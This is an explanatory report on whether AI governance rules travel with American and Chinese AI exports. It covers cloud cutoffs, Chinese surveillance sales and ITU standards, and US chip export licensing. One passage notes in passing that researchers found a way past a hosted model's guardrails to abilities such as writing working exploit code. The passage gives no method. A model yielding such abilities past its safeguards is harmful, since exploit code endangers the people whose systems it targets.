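# Rival AI governance models exported with American and Chinese AI technology

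## What an AI stack is and how rules can travel with it

The United States and China are the two main exporters of artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies sell chips, cloud computing and AI models abroad, and both governments promote those sales. Both governments also want other countries to adopt their views on how people should build, use and supervise AI. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), set up an export programme with the stated aim that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Three days later, China's government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan.

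Other countries that buy American or Chinese AI may also take on the supplier's rules. Whether they do affects the prospects for international AI safety. If buyers come under two incompatible sets of rules, common standards for testing and limiting dangerous systems become harder to reach. But exports could become a way to enforce such standards if exporters can make buyers comply with their conditions.

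### The layers, and who controls each after the sale

An AI stack is the full set of hardware and software that makes up a working AI system, a definition close to the one in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). The American order divides it into five parts: computing hardware with its storage, cloud services and networking; data pipelines and labelling; models; security measures; and applications for particular uses such as healthcare or farming. A full-stack export package offers all five together to a foreign buyer. The boundaries of the stack are loose, and *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, described much confusion inside and outside government about what the term covered.

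A state can own a layer of the stack without controlling it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe the infrastructure, make decisions about it and carry them out. A ministry that owns a data centre only foreign engineers can repair has considerable legal sovereignty but little operational sovereignty.

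Chips are the layer that the buyer most clearly owns. Once they are in the buyer's building, the supplier's leverage comes mostly from future deliveries, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports, can delay or refuse. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that Kazakhstan waited a long time for the parts of its first supercomputer because of US controls on chips from Nvidia, the dominant designer. They also counted 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", which are predesigned data centres for AI work. National telecoms companies often run these sites, but the chips and the design are Nvidia's.

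Cloud providers usually keep the machines and rent out their use. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, count this as an advantage for Washington, since a provider can limit or cut off computing power it supplies on demand. Cloud companies have responded to foreign unease with "sovereign" versions of their services. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access, which leaves the data unreadable to Microsoft. This protects the data but does much less to prevent a cutoff of the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably read that promise as an admission that the companies are still subject to American law.

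Of the layers in an AI stack, governments most often try to keep data at home. *Sovereign AI* (2025) distinguishes data localisation, a requirement to store data inside the country, from data sovereignty, which also includes control of the technology that stores and processes it. Localisation may give a regulator some oversight, but the regulator still doesn't control the foreign cloud service or pre-trained model that processes the data.

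How far rules can travel with a model depends mostly on how it is delivered. A hosted model stays on its supplier's servers and customers use it over a network. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. A government can restrict access to a hosted model, as the United States did in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis,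 describes the action as unprecedented because BIS had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and foreign customers regained access to Fable the next day. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity* that a government can withdraw a hosted model at any time by administrative order, usually leaving customers with no remedy under their contracts. Nobody could have recalled an open-weight model this way, because copies would already have been on other people's machines. China's government could still stop its companies from releasing later versions, so a country that relies on Chinese open weights can keep the model it has but may not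 get the next one.

Control of security measures is divided in the same way. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, so the supplier continues to supervise the product after the sale. With an open-weight model, whoever runs a copy decides which safeguards to keep.

Buyers have the most say over the application layer, since a hospital or a ministry chooses what its system is for. But keeping that control depends on the layers underneath. In June 2026, for example, businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their daily operations stopped mid-task.

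### Five channels

A governance model is a set of rules, standards, institutions and principles for how people build, use and supervise AI. The American order uses the phrase without defining it. Parts of a governance model can reach a buyer through at least five channels.

1. Export conditions are requirements that a buyer must meet to receive a technology or to keep receiving it. America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, calls for export deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", in a passage that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) quotes in *Promoting the Stack*.

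2. Defaults are choices that a developer builds into a model. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, gives the example of a Chinese language model that might censor text about the right to protest wherever in the world someone deployed it.

3. Technical standards are specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. Lu and Winter-Levy warn that China could build data centres abroad on condition that the host use Chinese standards, which would make it harder for a competitor's products to fit in later.

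4. Training reaches the officials who will write and apply a country's rules. China runs workshops and seminars for developing countries on building and governing AI.

5. Membership of an institution commits a government to shared procedures or positions. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026; Basu, writing two months earlier, expected Beijing to build agreement among its members and then take that agreement to the United Nations.

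These channels bind a buyer in different ways. A buyer that breaks an export condition can lose the next shipment or the service. A default takes effect without the consent of the buyer's government, which may not know about it, though a buyer with the technical skill can try to train it out of an open-weight model. Standards hold because replacing equipment is expensive. Training officials works by persuasion, and an official who has attended a seminar in Shanghai can still draft whatever law the minister wants. Membership falls somewhere in between, depending on what the members have promised and whether anyone checks that they comply.

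### Three kinds of rule

Governments use the words "security" and "standards" for rules with quite different purposes, and much of the argument over AI exports runs these together.

A safety standard is a stated requirement to test, secure or limit AI systems in order to prevent serious harm. For example, it might require developers to test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws before they release it. Rules against diversion aim to stop chips sold to a permitted buyer from reaching a forbidden one, such as a Chinese military laboratory. Even fully effective diversion rules can fail to prevent the harms that safety standards address, because a permitted buyer can still train a dangerous model. Political and content rules govern what a model may tell its users about governments, protests or history. Exporters may also ask for commercial loyalty. Lu and Winter-Levy want Washington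 to seek the removal of Chinese networking hardware from buyers' sensitive systems, which is partly a precaution against spying and partly a way to keep out a competitor.

One measure can serve several of these purposes. Good locks on a data centre keep a powerful model away from criminals and American technology away from China. The June 2026 directive also had mixed purposes. The reported concern was safety, because researchers had found a way past the guardrails to abilities such as writing working exploit code. But one of the two legal grounds that Mayer Brown identifies was a rule on diversion, meant for cases where goods might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The licence requirement covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Because the government had published no safety standard for anyone to meet, the episode is not a clear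 case of a government enforcing one through export law.

### Large markets and infrastructure as sources of influence

Scholars had studied how one jurisdiction's rules spread to others well before AI exports became a political issue. In the best-known account, *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that the European Union (EU) sets rules for much of world commerce without needing treaties or other governments' cooperation. Companies must follow European rules to sell in Europe, and they often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere.

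*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out the conditions this requires. The jurisdiction must have a large domestic market, the capacity to regulate it and a willingness to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. The company must also gain more from following one worldwide standard than several local ones, as it does when splitting its production between standards is technically, legally or economically impractical. Bradford calls the result a de facto Brussels effect when companies change their conduct. It becomes de jure when those companies then lobby their own governments to adopt the European rule so that local competitors bear the same costs.

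*The Beijing Effect*, by the legal scholars Erie and Streinz (2021), argues that China does not have this kind of influence over data rules. International companies don't want to apply Chinese data law worldwide, and they can store and process data differently for China at tolerable cost. The paper finds that China's influence comes through other mechanisms. Some governments copy China's idea of "data sovereignty", meaning state control over data and its movement. Chinese companies help write technical standards, which foreign firms adopt so that their products will work with Chinese ones. Chinese companies also build the cables, networks and data centres on which a developing country's digital economy will run.

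Erie and Streinz put more weight on demand from host countries than on pressure from Beijing. They reject the common claim that China exports a ready-made "China model" of authoritarian control, arguing that no agreed model exists and that host governments adapt what they borrow. They also find it paradoxical that a government that buys Chinese infrastructure to control its own data comes to depend on companies that the Chinese party-state influences to varying degrees. They wrote about data governance, and AI raises some questions they did not consider, but their distinction between governing by law and governing by infrastructure applies well to AI too.

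A regulator with a large market has power over the companies that sell there. The EU can use this power without a leading company of its own in the industry or the agreement of any foreign government. A supplier of infrastructure, by contrast, has power only over its customers. Woodward and Rogoyski connect the supplier's power to the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on global networks. A state at the hub of a network can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. A supplier's power grows the harder it is for customers to switch, and shrinks when another supplier sells something good enough. It is also harder for outsiders to study than the EU's power, because the EU publishes its regulations, while most of the memoranda between China and its partner countries remain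 undisclosed.

Bradford's point about companies that cannot split their production applies only partly to AI, because a developer can give a model different settings in different countries. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in an evening, so Americans also lost access to the models because of a rule about foreigners.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that AI governance will fragment, with countries following incompatible safety rules or refusing to accept each other's tests. The theory behind it comes from the political scientist Daniel Drezner, whose argument Bradford summarises and disputes. In her summary, great powers produce common rules when they agree. When they disagree, they produce rival standards and recruit allies to them until one side reaches a tipping point. Bradford replies that companies may converge on the stricter rule even while governments disagree,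 if the conditions for the Brussels effect hold.

If fragmentation is under way, a country's AI rules should follow from whether it buys American or Chinese systems. Buyers would write their supplier's requirements into their laws and contracts, and a developer could not satisfy both sets of requirements with one product. Neither group of countries would accept the other's safety certificates, and each country would join its supplier's institutions but not the rival's. Differences in political content alone would not be enough to show fragmentation, since two countries can censor different things and still accept the same test for dangerous capabilities.

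The other prediction is leverage, an exporter's ability to make a buyer keep a condition by threatening to withhold something the buyer values. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) describes leverage as a middle course for the United States between control, which would confine the most advanced technology to a few close allies, and diffusion, which would spread American products as fast as possible. Its supporters include people who want international standards for AI safety and security, as well as more traditional foreign-policy thinkers who want influence over undecided states.

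Evidence that a supplier has leverage over a buyer should include a written condition, a change in the buyer's conduct to meet it, a way to check compliance, and a supplier that withheld deliveries or service after a breach, or at least credibly threatened to. A sale and a friendly communiqué would not be enough. For leverage over safety, the condition would have to concern testing, securing or limiting dangerous systems. A promise not to resell chips would show that the exporter had bargaining power, but not whether it would use that power for safety.

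The predictions overlap, since two exporters that each imposed different safety rules on their own customers would together produce fragmentation. Threats can also drive buyers away. Europe, though a close ally, paid for its own satellite navigation system because Washington could deny others the use of GPS, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect something similar in AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries afraid of another sudden withdrawal may turn to Chinese products.

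Both predictions could also fail because the rules hardly reach the buyer. Basu reported in May 2026 that developing countries were using Chinese AI products selectively and attending Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's wider programme for governing AI. A government that buys from both exporters and writes its own rules, or writes none, would be evidence against both predictions.

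## Chinese surveillance exports: the earlier evidence on technology and governance

Chinese companies had been selling surveillance systems abroad for more than a decade before either the American or the Chinese government began promoting exports of whole AI stacks. Researchers have had time to count those sales and study the countries that bought the systems, so this trade is the best-documented precedent for governance rules spreading with exported technology.

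### What Chinese companies sold, and who paid

The sales were part of the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Basu writes that the exports ranged from 5G mobile networks to facial recognition and were often cheaper and easier to deploy than Western products.

Huawei, the largest supplier, called its main surveillance product a "safe city". *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, by the political scientist Greitens (2020), describes how one worked. A central platform gathered data from street cameras, criminal records and other government databases. Software matched faces and licence plates, and officials monitored the results from one or more command centres. Several companies might supply parts of the same project, and some cities reportedly combined Chinese and Western technology.

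Greitens and a research team found platforms of this kind in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Huawei claimed to have them in over 700 cities across more than 100 countries and regions, though it had a commercial reason to exaggerate. Steven Feldstein's index for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American think tank, used a broader definition that included facial recognition and "smart policing" as well as safe cities. It listed 75 countries that used AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32.

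Chinese lenders financed some of the projects. In November 2018, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the Philippines agreed to have Huawei and a Chinese construction company build a system of 12,000 cameras. A loan from China Eximbank, a state bank, was to cover about 94% of the roughly $400 million cost. The Carnegie Endowment index noted loans on easy terms in Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan, countries that might not otherwise have been able to buy the equipment. Huawei also gave the French town of Valenciennes a showcase system in 2017.

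Some buyers set their own conditions. In the Philippines, Malta and Serbia, the argument was over whether a Chinese system could meet local rules on data and privacy. When Philippine legislators worried that China could obtain the data, the interior secretary replied that Filipinos would handle all data and manage the project. In Malta, where citizens objected to facial recognition, the director of the Huawei project said that the company would not operate the equipment or have direct access to it, even for technical support. Serbia's interior minister announced in January 2019 that Belgrade would have thousands of Huawei cameras capable of facial recognition. SHARE Foundation's *Beyond the Face* (2024) describes nearly five years of campaigning against the plan, under three interior ministers.

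### The trade in facial-recognition AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough attempt to measure this trade. They started with the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's index and confirmed 313 AI deals in them. They then searched company websites and news reports for other sales by the same firms, and repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance companies in a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by Chinese companies and 215 by American ones.

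China exports large amounts of most things, so raw totals can mislead. The economists compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, including robotic and genomic products, and checked whether each pair of countries traded in each category. They adjusted for the size of the two economies and the distance between them. China was 47 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country than its other advanced exports and other countries' export patterns would predict.

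The comparison of buyers uses the Polity score, a standard rating of political regimes, to separate mature democracies from weak democracies and autocracies. The table gives the average number of surveillance AI deals per importing country among the 100 largest economies.

| Exporter | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
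| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much overall, partly because they tend to be richer. But after the adjustments, weak democracies and autocracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, relative to their purchases of other advanced Chinese goods. The equivalent figure for American exports was close to zero. IBM, Microsoft and Google had each announced some limits on such sales, starting in 2018. But China's sales already leaned towards less democratic buyers before then, though less strongly.

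Beraja and colleagues also looked at when governments bought surveillance AI. They measured unrest with a database of news reports of events such as protests, threats and violence. In weak democracies and autocracies, when unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. Purchases did not rise before unrest did. They found no similar pattern in mature democracies, or in purchases of American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese goods. Imports of Chinese weapons did follow a similar pattern.

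Countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest also tended to hold less free and fair elections by the end of the period. Only one of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought the most during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least.

The study's design cannot establish that Chinese cameras weaken democracy. A government that has decided to crack down may buy cameras, buy weapons and harass the opposition in the same year, and the economists suggest that such a decision may explain both the purchases and the weaker elections. They also found a decline of similar size, though less certain, where these regimes bought American systems during unrest. That is hard to reconcile with an effect specific to Chinese technology.

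The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is better, because imports show no upward trend before the unrest. But the data are annual, so they cannot show whether a deal came before or after protests in the same year. The simplest estimate also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although it passes after allowing for each country's own trend over time.

The data also come largely from what companies chose to announce, and they include a price for only about 5% of deals. They record which systems governments and companies bought, but not how the police used them. IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, complained in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that Feldstein had confused ordinary cameras with AI in his index. Beraja and colleagues reduced that problem by having research assistants check every deal. Their main results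 hold when they leave out American exports, which companies might have under-reported.

### Chinese supply or local demand

One explanation is that the trade is driven mostly by China's government, which wants influence abroad and attracts customers through loans and diplomacy. A competing explanation is that demand drives the trade, because officials in the buying countries want to reduce crime or control opponents and choose a supplier that offers what they need at a price they can afford.

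Greitens found that countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt its platforms, as were countries with high crime rates. Adoption had little to do with how democratic a country was. Feldstein likewise called regime type "a poor predictor" of which governments would adopt AI surveillance. In the Carnegie Endowment index, 51% of advanced democracies used it, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had such systems.

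These findings and the trade study mostly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Greitens and Feldstein asked which countries had the technology, and rich democracies can afford plenty of it. Beraja and colleagues asked which countries bought more of it than their wealth and other imports would predict. Across all exporters, less democratic countries exceeded that prediction by only about three percentage points. The large difference was in purchases from China.

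The evidence on who buys Chinese surveillance AI, and when, favours the demand-side explanation. The trade study found that purchases followed unrest in the buyers' own countries. Recipients of Chinese aid were not more likely to buy the technology, as they should have been if Beijing's money were the main cause. Nor did Chinese construction and infrastructure investment rise with unrest. Governments that cannot or will not buy from China can also buy elsewhere. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) gives the example of Pakistan, which bought an $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic from the Canadian company Sandvine.

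Supply better explains why so many buyers chose Chinese products. Earlier research by the trade study's team found that contracts with Chinese police gave companies both money and large amounts of surveillance video for training their algorithms. Companies that won those contracts became more likely to export. China's way of governing therefore affected what foreign buyers could get, because police contracts had helped pay for products suited to political control. State export subsidies may also have helped, but the trade data do not allow a direct test. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) similarly holds that Chinese promotion shapes adoption while local governments pursue their own aims.

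More recent research examines relationships between police forces. According to a summary on the page for the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), Greitens and a co-author reported in June 2026 that China had signed at least 205 police and security cooperation agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006. Another study from the centre, in October 2026, documented Chinese construction of police training facilities in Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan. Training and advice could spread Chinese methods even to countries that buy their cameras elsewhere, which a database of equipment sales would miss. But a count of agreements doesn't show whether police behaved differently afterwards.

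Documents leaked in September 2025 from within China's system of internet controls show how China exports censorship equipment, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*. Still, Basu attributes the worldwide spread of online controls mainly to domestic politics. India and Indonesia, both democracies, have increasingly used tactics such as internet shutdowns and content blocking without simply copying China.

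### Facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union

Chinese companies also tried to shape technical standards for surveillance, mainly through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose voting members are governments. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported on leaked documents about these efforts. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) named ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom among the companies seeking approval for standards that would let different firms' surveillance products work together.

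One draft covered much more than compatibility. According to ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), it required systems to keep a database of facial features that included race and skin colour. It also suggested uses such as police checks on people in public places and comparing a list of fugitives with images of the local population. Human rights lawyers objected that such passages were policy recommendations written as a technical specification.

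The leak caused alarm partly because developing nations, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, adopt ITU standards as policy more often than other countries do. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours industry-led standards, replied that the standards are voluntary and that Russia and several Middle Eastern states had tried and failed to make them compulsory. ITIF could not tell who, if anyone, used the ITU's 2012 standard for inspecting the contents of internet traffic.

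The ITU never adopted the facial-recognition standard. Its record for *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017) shows that work began in November 2017. In 2020, after the leak, the draft moved to the ITU's traditional approval process, which is slower and requires formal consultation of member states. Nineteen European countries and the EU proposed dropping the draft in April 2021, in a document filed as ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), and the study group agreed to stop work that month. The draft therefore never became binding anywhere through the ITU, although governments could still borrow its text.

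Less controversial surveillance standards continued to advance. At the same April meeting, the group completed texts on camera architecture, processing surveillance video close to the camera, and testing surveillance networks (ITU, 2021). In *H.626.5(Rev.): Updated text proposed for Consent* (ITU, 2022), Huawei, China Telecom and a Beijing security company proposed a revision of another standard. In December 2025 the ITU approved *H.627.4* (2025), which sets protocols for systems that train video surveillance algorithms. These standards could influence what cities buy if governments write them into laws or tenders, but ITU approval alone does not oblige any government to do so.

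### How far the precedent applies to general-purpose AI

Sales of surveillance AI may be a poor guide to who will buy Chinese general-purpose AI. In the trade study, surveillance AI was the only advanced technology that China sold disproportionately to weak democracies and autocracies. A model that writes software or drafts a clinic's letters has little to do with controlling protests, so its customers may look more like the buyers of Chinese robots, who come from all kinds of regime.

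The finding that local politics matters seems more likely to carry over to AI models. Beraja and colleagues found no consistent decline in elections in mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI, and campaigners in Belgrade could contest a Chinese system under Serbian law. A country with working courts and an active opposition has a similar chance to impose its own rules on a foreign model, though a model's built-in content rules are harder to notice than street cameras.

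The surveillance trade offers very little evidence about leverage. The databases record sales and the presence of technology, so they cannot show whether Beijing ever made deliveries depend on a buyer's conduct. Basu argues that Huawei's position in many countries' networks gives China leverage, but China could hold that position without using it to enforce a rule.

The precedent is weakest on safety standards. The best-documented disputes concerned privacy and political control, and the conditions that did appear were mostly ones buyers wanted. International law added few others. Most of the international frameworks for facial recognition listed by IDOS (2025), a German development research institute, are voluntary. The Council of Europe's data protection convention is legally binding but has limited reach beyond Europe, while the largest markets for Chinese safe cities included Asia, Africa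 and Latin America.

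## US chip export rules as a source of security conditions

The United States openly makes deliveries of AI chips depend on how buyers behave, whereas researchers have found little evidence that China did the same with surveillance equipment. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its conditions, applies them even to chips made abroad with American technology, and can stop supplies to a buyer that breaks them. If any export can spread safety standards to other countries, advanced chips seem the best candidate. But so far BIS has used this power almost entirely to keep chips and computing power from China and other rivals, and has asked buyers for very little evidence that they develop or use AI safely.

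### How a chip licence works

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. For AI chips, BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class. Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used to train AI models, has a TPP of about 15,800.

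The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can grant a licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it. It can also create a licence exception, which lets exporters ship without applying if the buyer meets set requirements. Either way, the exporter has to pass the requirements on to the buyer, and the buyer's own government usually doesn't have to agree to anything.

In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared buyers there would pass chips to China. It also began requiring a licence for sales to any company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips were going to that company's office elsewhere, such as in Singapore.

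BIS can approve a buyer in advance as a validated end user, which lets exporters ship to it without a separate licence for each sale. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) made data centres eligible. Operators might have to give BIS details of their customers and security measures, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade publication, and the host government had to give an assurance that the technology would be "safe and secure". The assurance covered the equipment but not the models trained on it.

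### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its most ambitious chip rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS did not intend to refuse most sales. It wanted a worldwide requirement partly so that it could "impose conditions that reduce the overall risk" on sales to buyers it considered fairly safe.

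Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, kept nearly free access. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence once they had certified that they would not pass them to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The existing near-ban continued for China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS capped the number of chips that all other countries could buy. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts about 120 countries in this middle group.

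The table gives the main limits for the middle group. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) converts several of them into numbers of H100s, and the other figures use the same conversion.

| Route to chips | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per company per year | 1,700 |
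| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences after an agreement with Washington | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country for 2025–2027 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

The last route was open to data centre companies from any country not under an arms embargo. BIS set the route's limits so that an approved company would stay about 12 months behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. An operator in Brazil or India could therefore meet every security requirement and still not be allowed a cluster of that size.

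Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply to become universal validated end users, a status that let them build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and its allies, and no more than 7% in any one non-allied country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

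The rule also covered model weights, the trained parameters of a model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Exporters would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and BIS would normally refuse licences for destinations outside the allied group. The rule did not cover open-weight models or any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, and it placed no new limits on hosted models.

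### Duties on foreign data centres

A foreign operator that wanted validated status had to let Washington look closely at its business. It had to tell BIS about its dealings with governments and militaries in arms-embargoed countries, including sales and contracts. If different companies owned and operated the chips, both needed approval. A universal validated end user had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. The guidelines, in the copy of the regulations kept by CustomsMobile, also required:

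- a plan or track record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards;
- compliance with American export law;
- freedom from ties to foreign military and intelligence users of the kinds BIS restricts;
- a plan or track record of respecting human rights.

Most of these duties were meant to prevent diversion. Questions about Chinese contracts and military ties help BIS judge whether an operator might pass on chips or rent them to the wrong customer. Guards, background checks and network security make it harder to steal the hardware or the models stored on it.

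The human-rights guideline concerned how people used AI. BIS had named mass surveillance among the risks of advanced models, and an operator with a record of assisting it could presumably have been denied approval. But respect for human rights is a broad test of an operator's character, and BIS would learn little from it about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The conditions on model weights can most reasonably be called a safety standard. Besides its concerns about China, BIS worried that a terrorist group could steal an advanced model and keep its abilities permanently. It pointed out that anyone holding the weights can more easily remove the safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Requiring companies to secure weights against theft would reduce that danger regardless of who tried to steal them.

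BIS also argued that slowing the spread of the largest clusters and most advanced weights would give people time to study the risks of each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" first. Yet BIS did not require any developer to produce those mitigations or to test a model before release. The rule would have let a company in California or London train a dangerous model with as many chips as it could buy. The role it gave the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's model-testing body, was to help decide which closed models were less capable than the best open-weight model and so needed no licence.

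Given the text of the chip rules, the claim that they only protect the United States from its rivals is slightly too strong, but the exceptions had no practical effect. Companies did not have to meet the special security requirements for model weights until January 2026, and BIS had abandoned the rule by then.

### Objections and the argument for leverage

The restrictions drew objections at once. An analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), called them unprecedented in scope and scale and reported that many people thought them overzealous or misguided. American companies had built much of their business on selling chips and cloud services abroad. Oracle, which runs cloud data centres in many countries, wanted to "flood the zone" with American products.

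Governments in the middle group, including India and Israel, complained that Washington had left them out of the favoured group, which also excluded Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The rule stated no procedure for moving to a higher group. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this gave developing countries the impression that Washington meant to shut them out permanently.

The two Carnegie Endowment authors nevertheless defended the basic design. They argued that it combined control, export promotion and leverage, the aims Winter-Levy had set out earlier. The United States could double the national cap of a government that promised to protect its chips, and an operator that accepted the security duties could get far more chips than under ordinary licences. The United States could offer these rewards only because it had first imposed a limit, and they warned that scrapping all restrictions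 outside the arms-embargoed group would give up that leverage.

They also thought Washington could easily ask for too much. The State and Commerce Departments had few people to negotiate dozens of separate agreements, and the Biden administration had needed months to help settle one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. If Washington restricted chip exports to every country, other countries would also have a stronger reason to help China make its own chips.

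Two analysts who favoured using leverage suggested that the United States might demand that Gulf states stop investing in Chinese AI and chips. It could ask India to lower trade barriers, buy American instead of Russian oil and gas, and act against chip smuggling. They noted that the administration might also ask for more military spending or looser regulation of American technology companies. Their examples did not include testing models for dangerous abilities.

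On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. It told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). As a result, nobody found out whether foreign operators would have accepted the security duties in return for more chips.

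### After the repeal

For the next 18 months BIS mostly relied on its older controls. Companies still needed licences to sell to China and to the countries added in 2023, and the US government negotiated separate chip agreements with Gulf governments.

BIS also began to attach conditions to some sales to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a general policy of refusing licences for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. Buyers had to screen their customers to prevent anyone on a US prohibited list or tied to a foreign military from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). BIS also required third-party testing in the United States and limited the volume of sales. The rule is good evidence that BIS can write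 detailed conditions for a reluctant buyer, and that it chose conditions about military access.

The Diffusion Rule caused legal confusion even after BIS stopped enforcing it. BIS had moved part of its 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies into the rule, and exporters asked whether that part had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that it had not, so supplying chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country still required a licence. But legitimate data centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, at least until BIS told them otherwise.

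Neither the 2023 requirement nor the guidance dealt with renting chips. BIS had long advised that remote use was not an export, and that advice covered computing power as well as software. Under the old rules, a Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in a Malaysian data centre that it could not lawfully buy. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), American controls did not stop foreign data centres from serving customers in countries where the chips could not have been sent without a licence.

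### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In a press release of 15 November, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule to close this gap. The release described the chips as "super intelligence" technology, the Trump administration's new term for AI. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. An interim final rule can take effect before the public comments. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often keep this procedure for emergencies.

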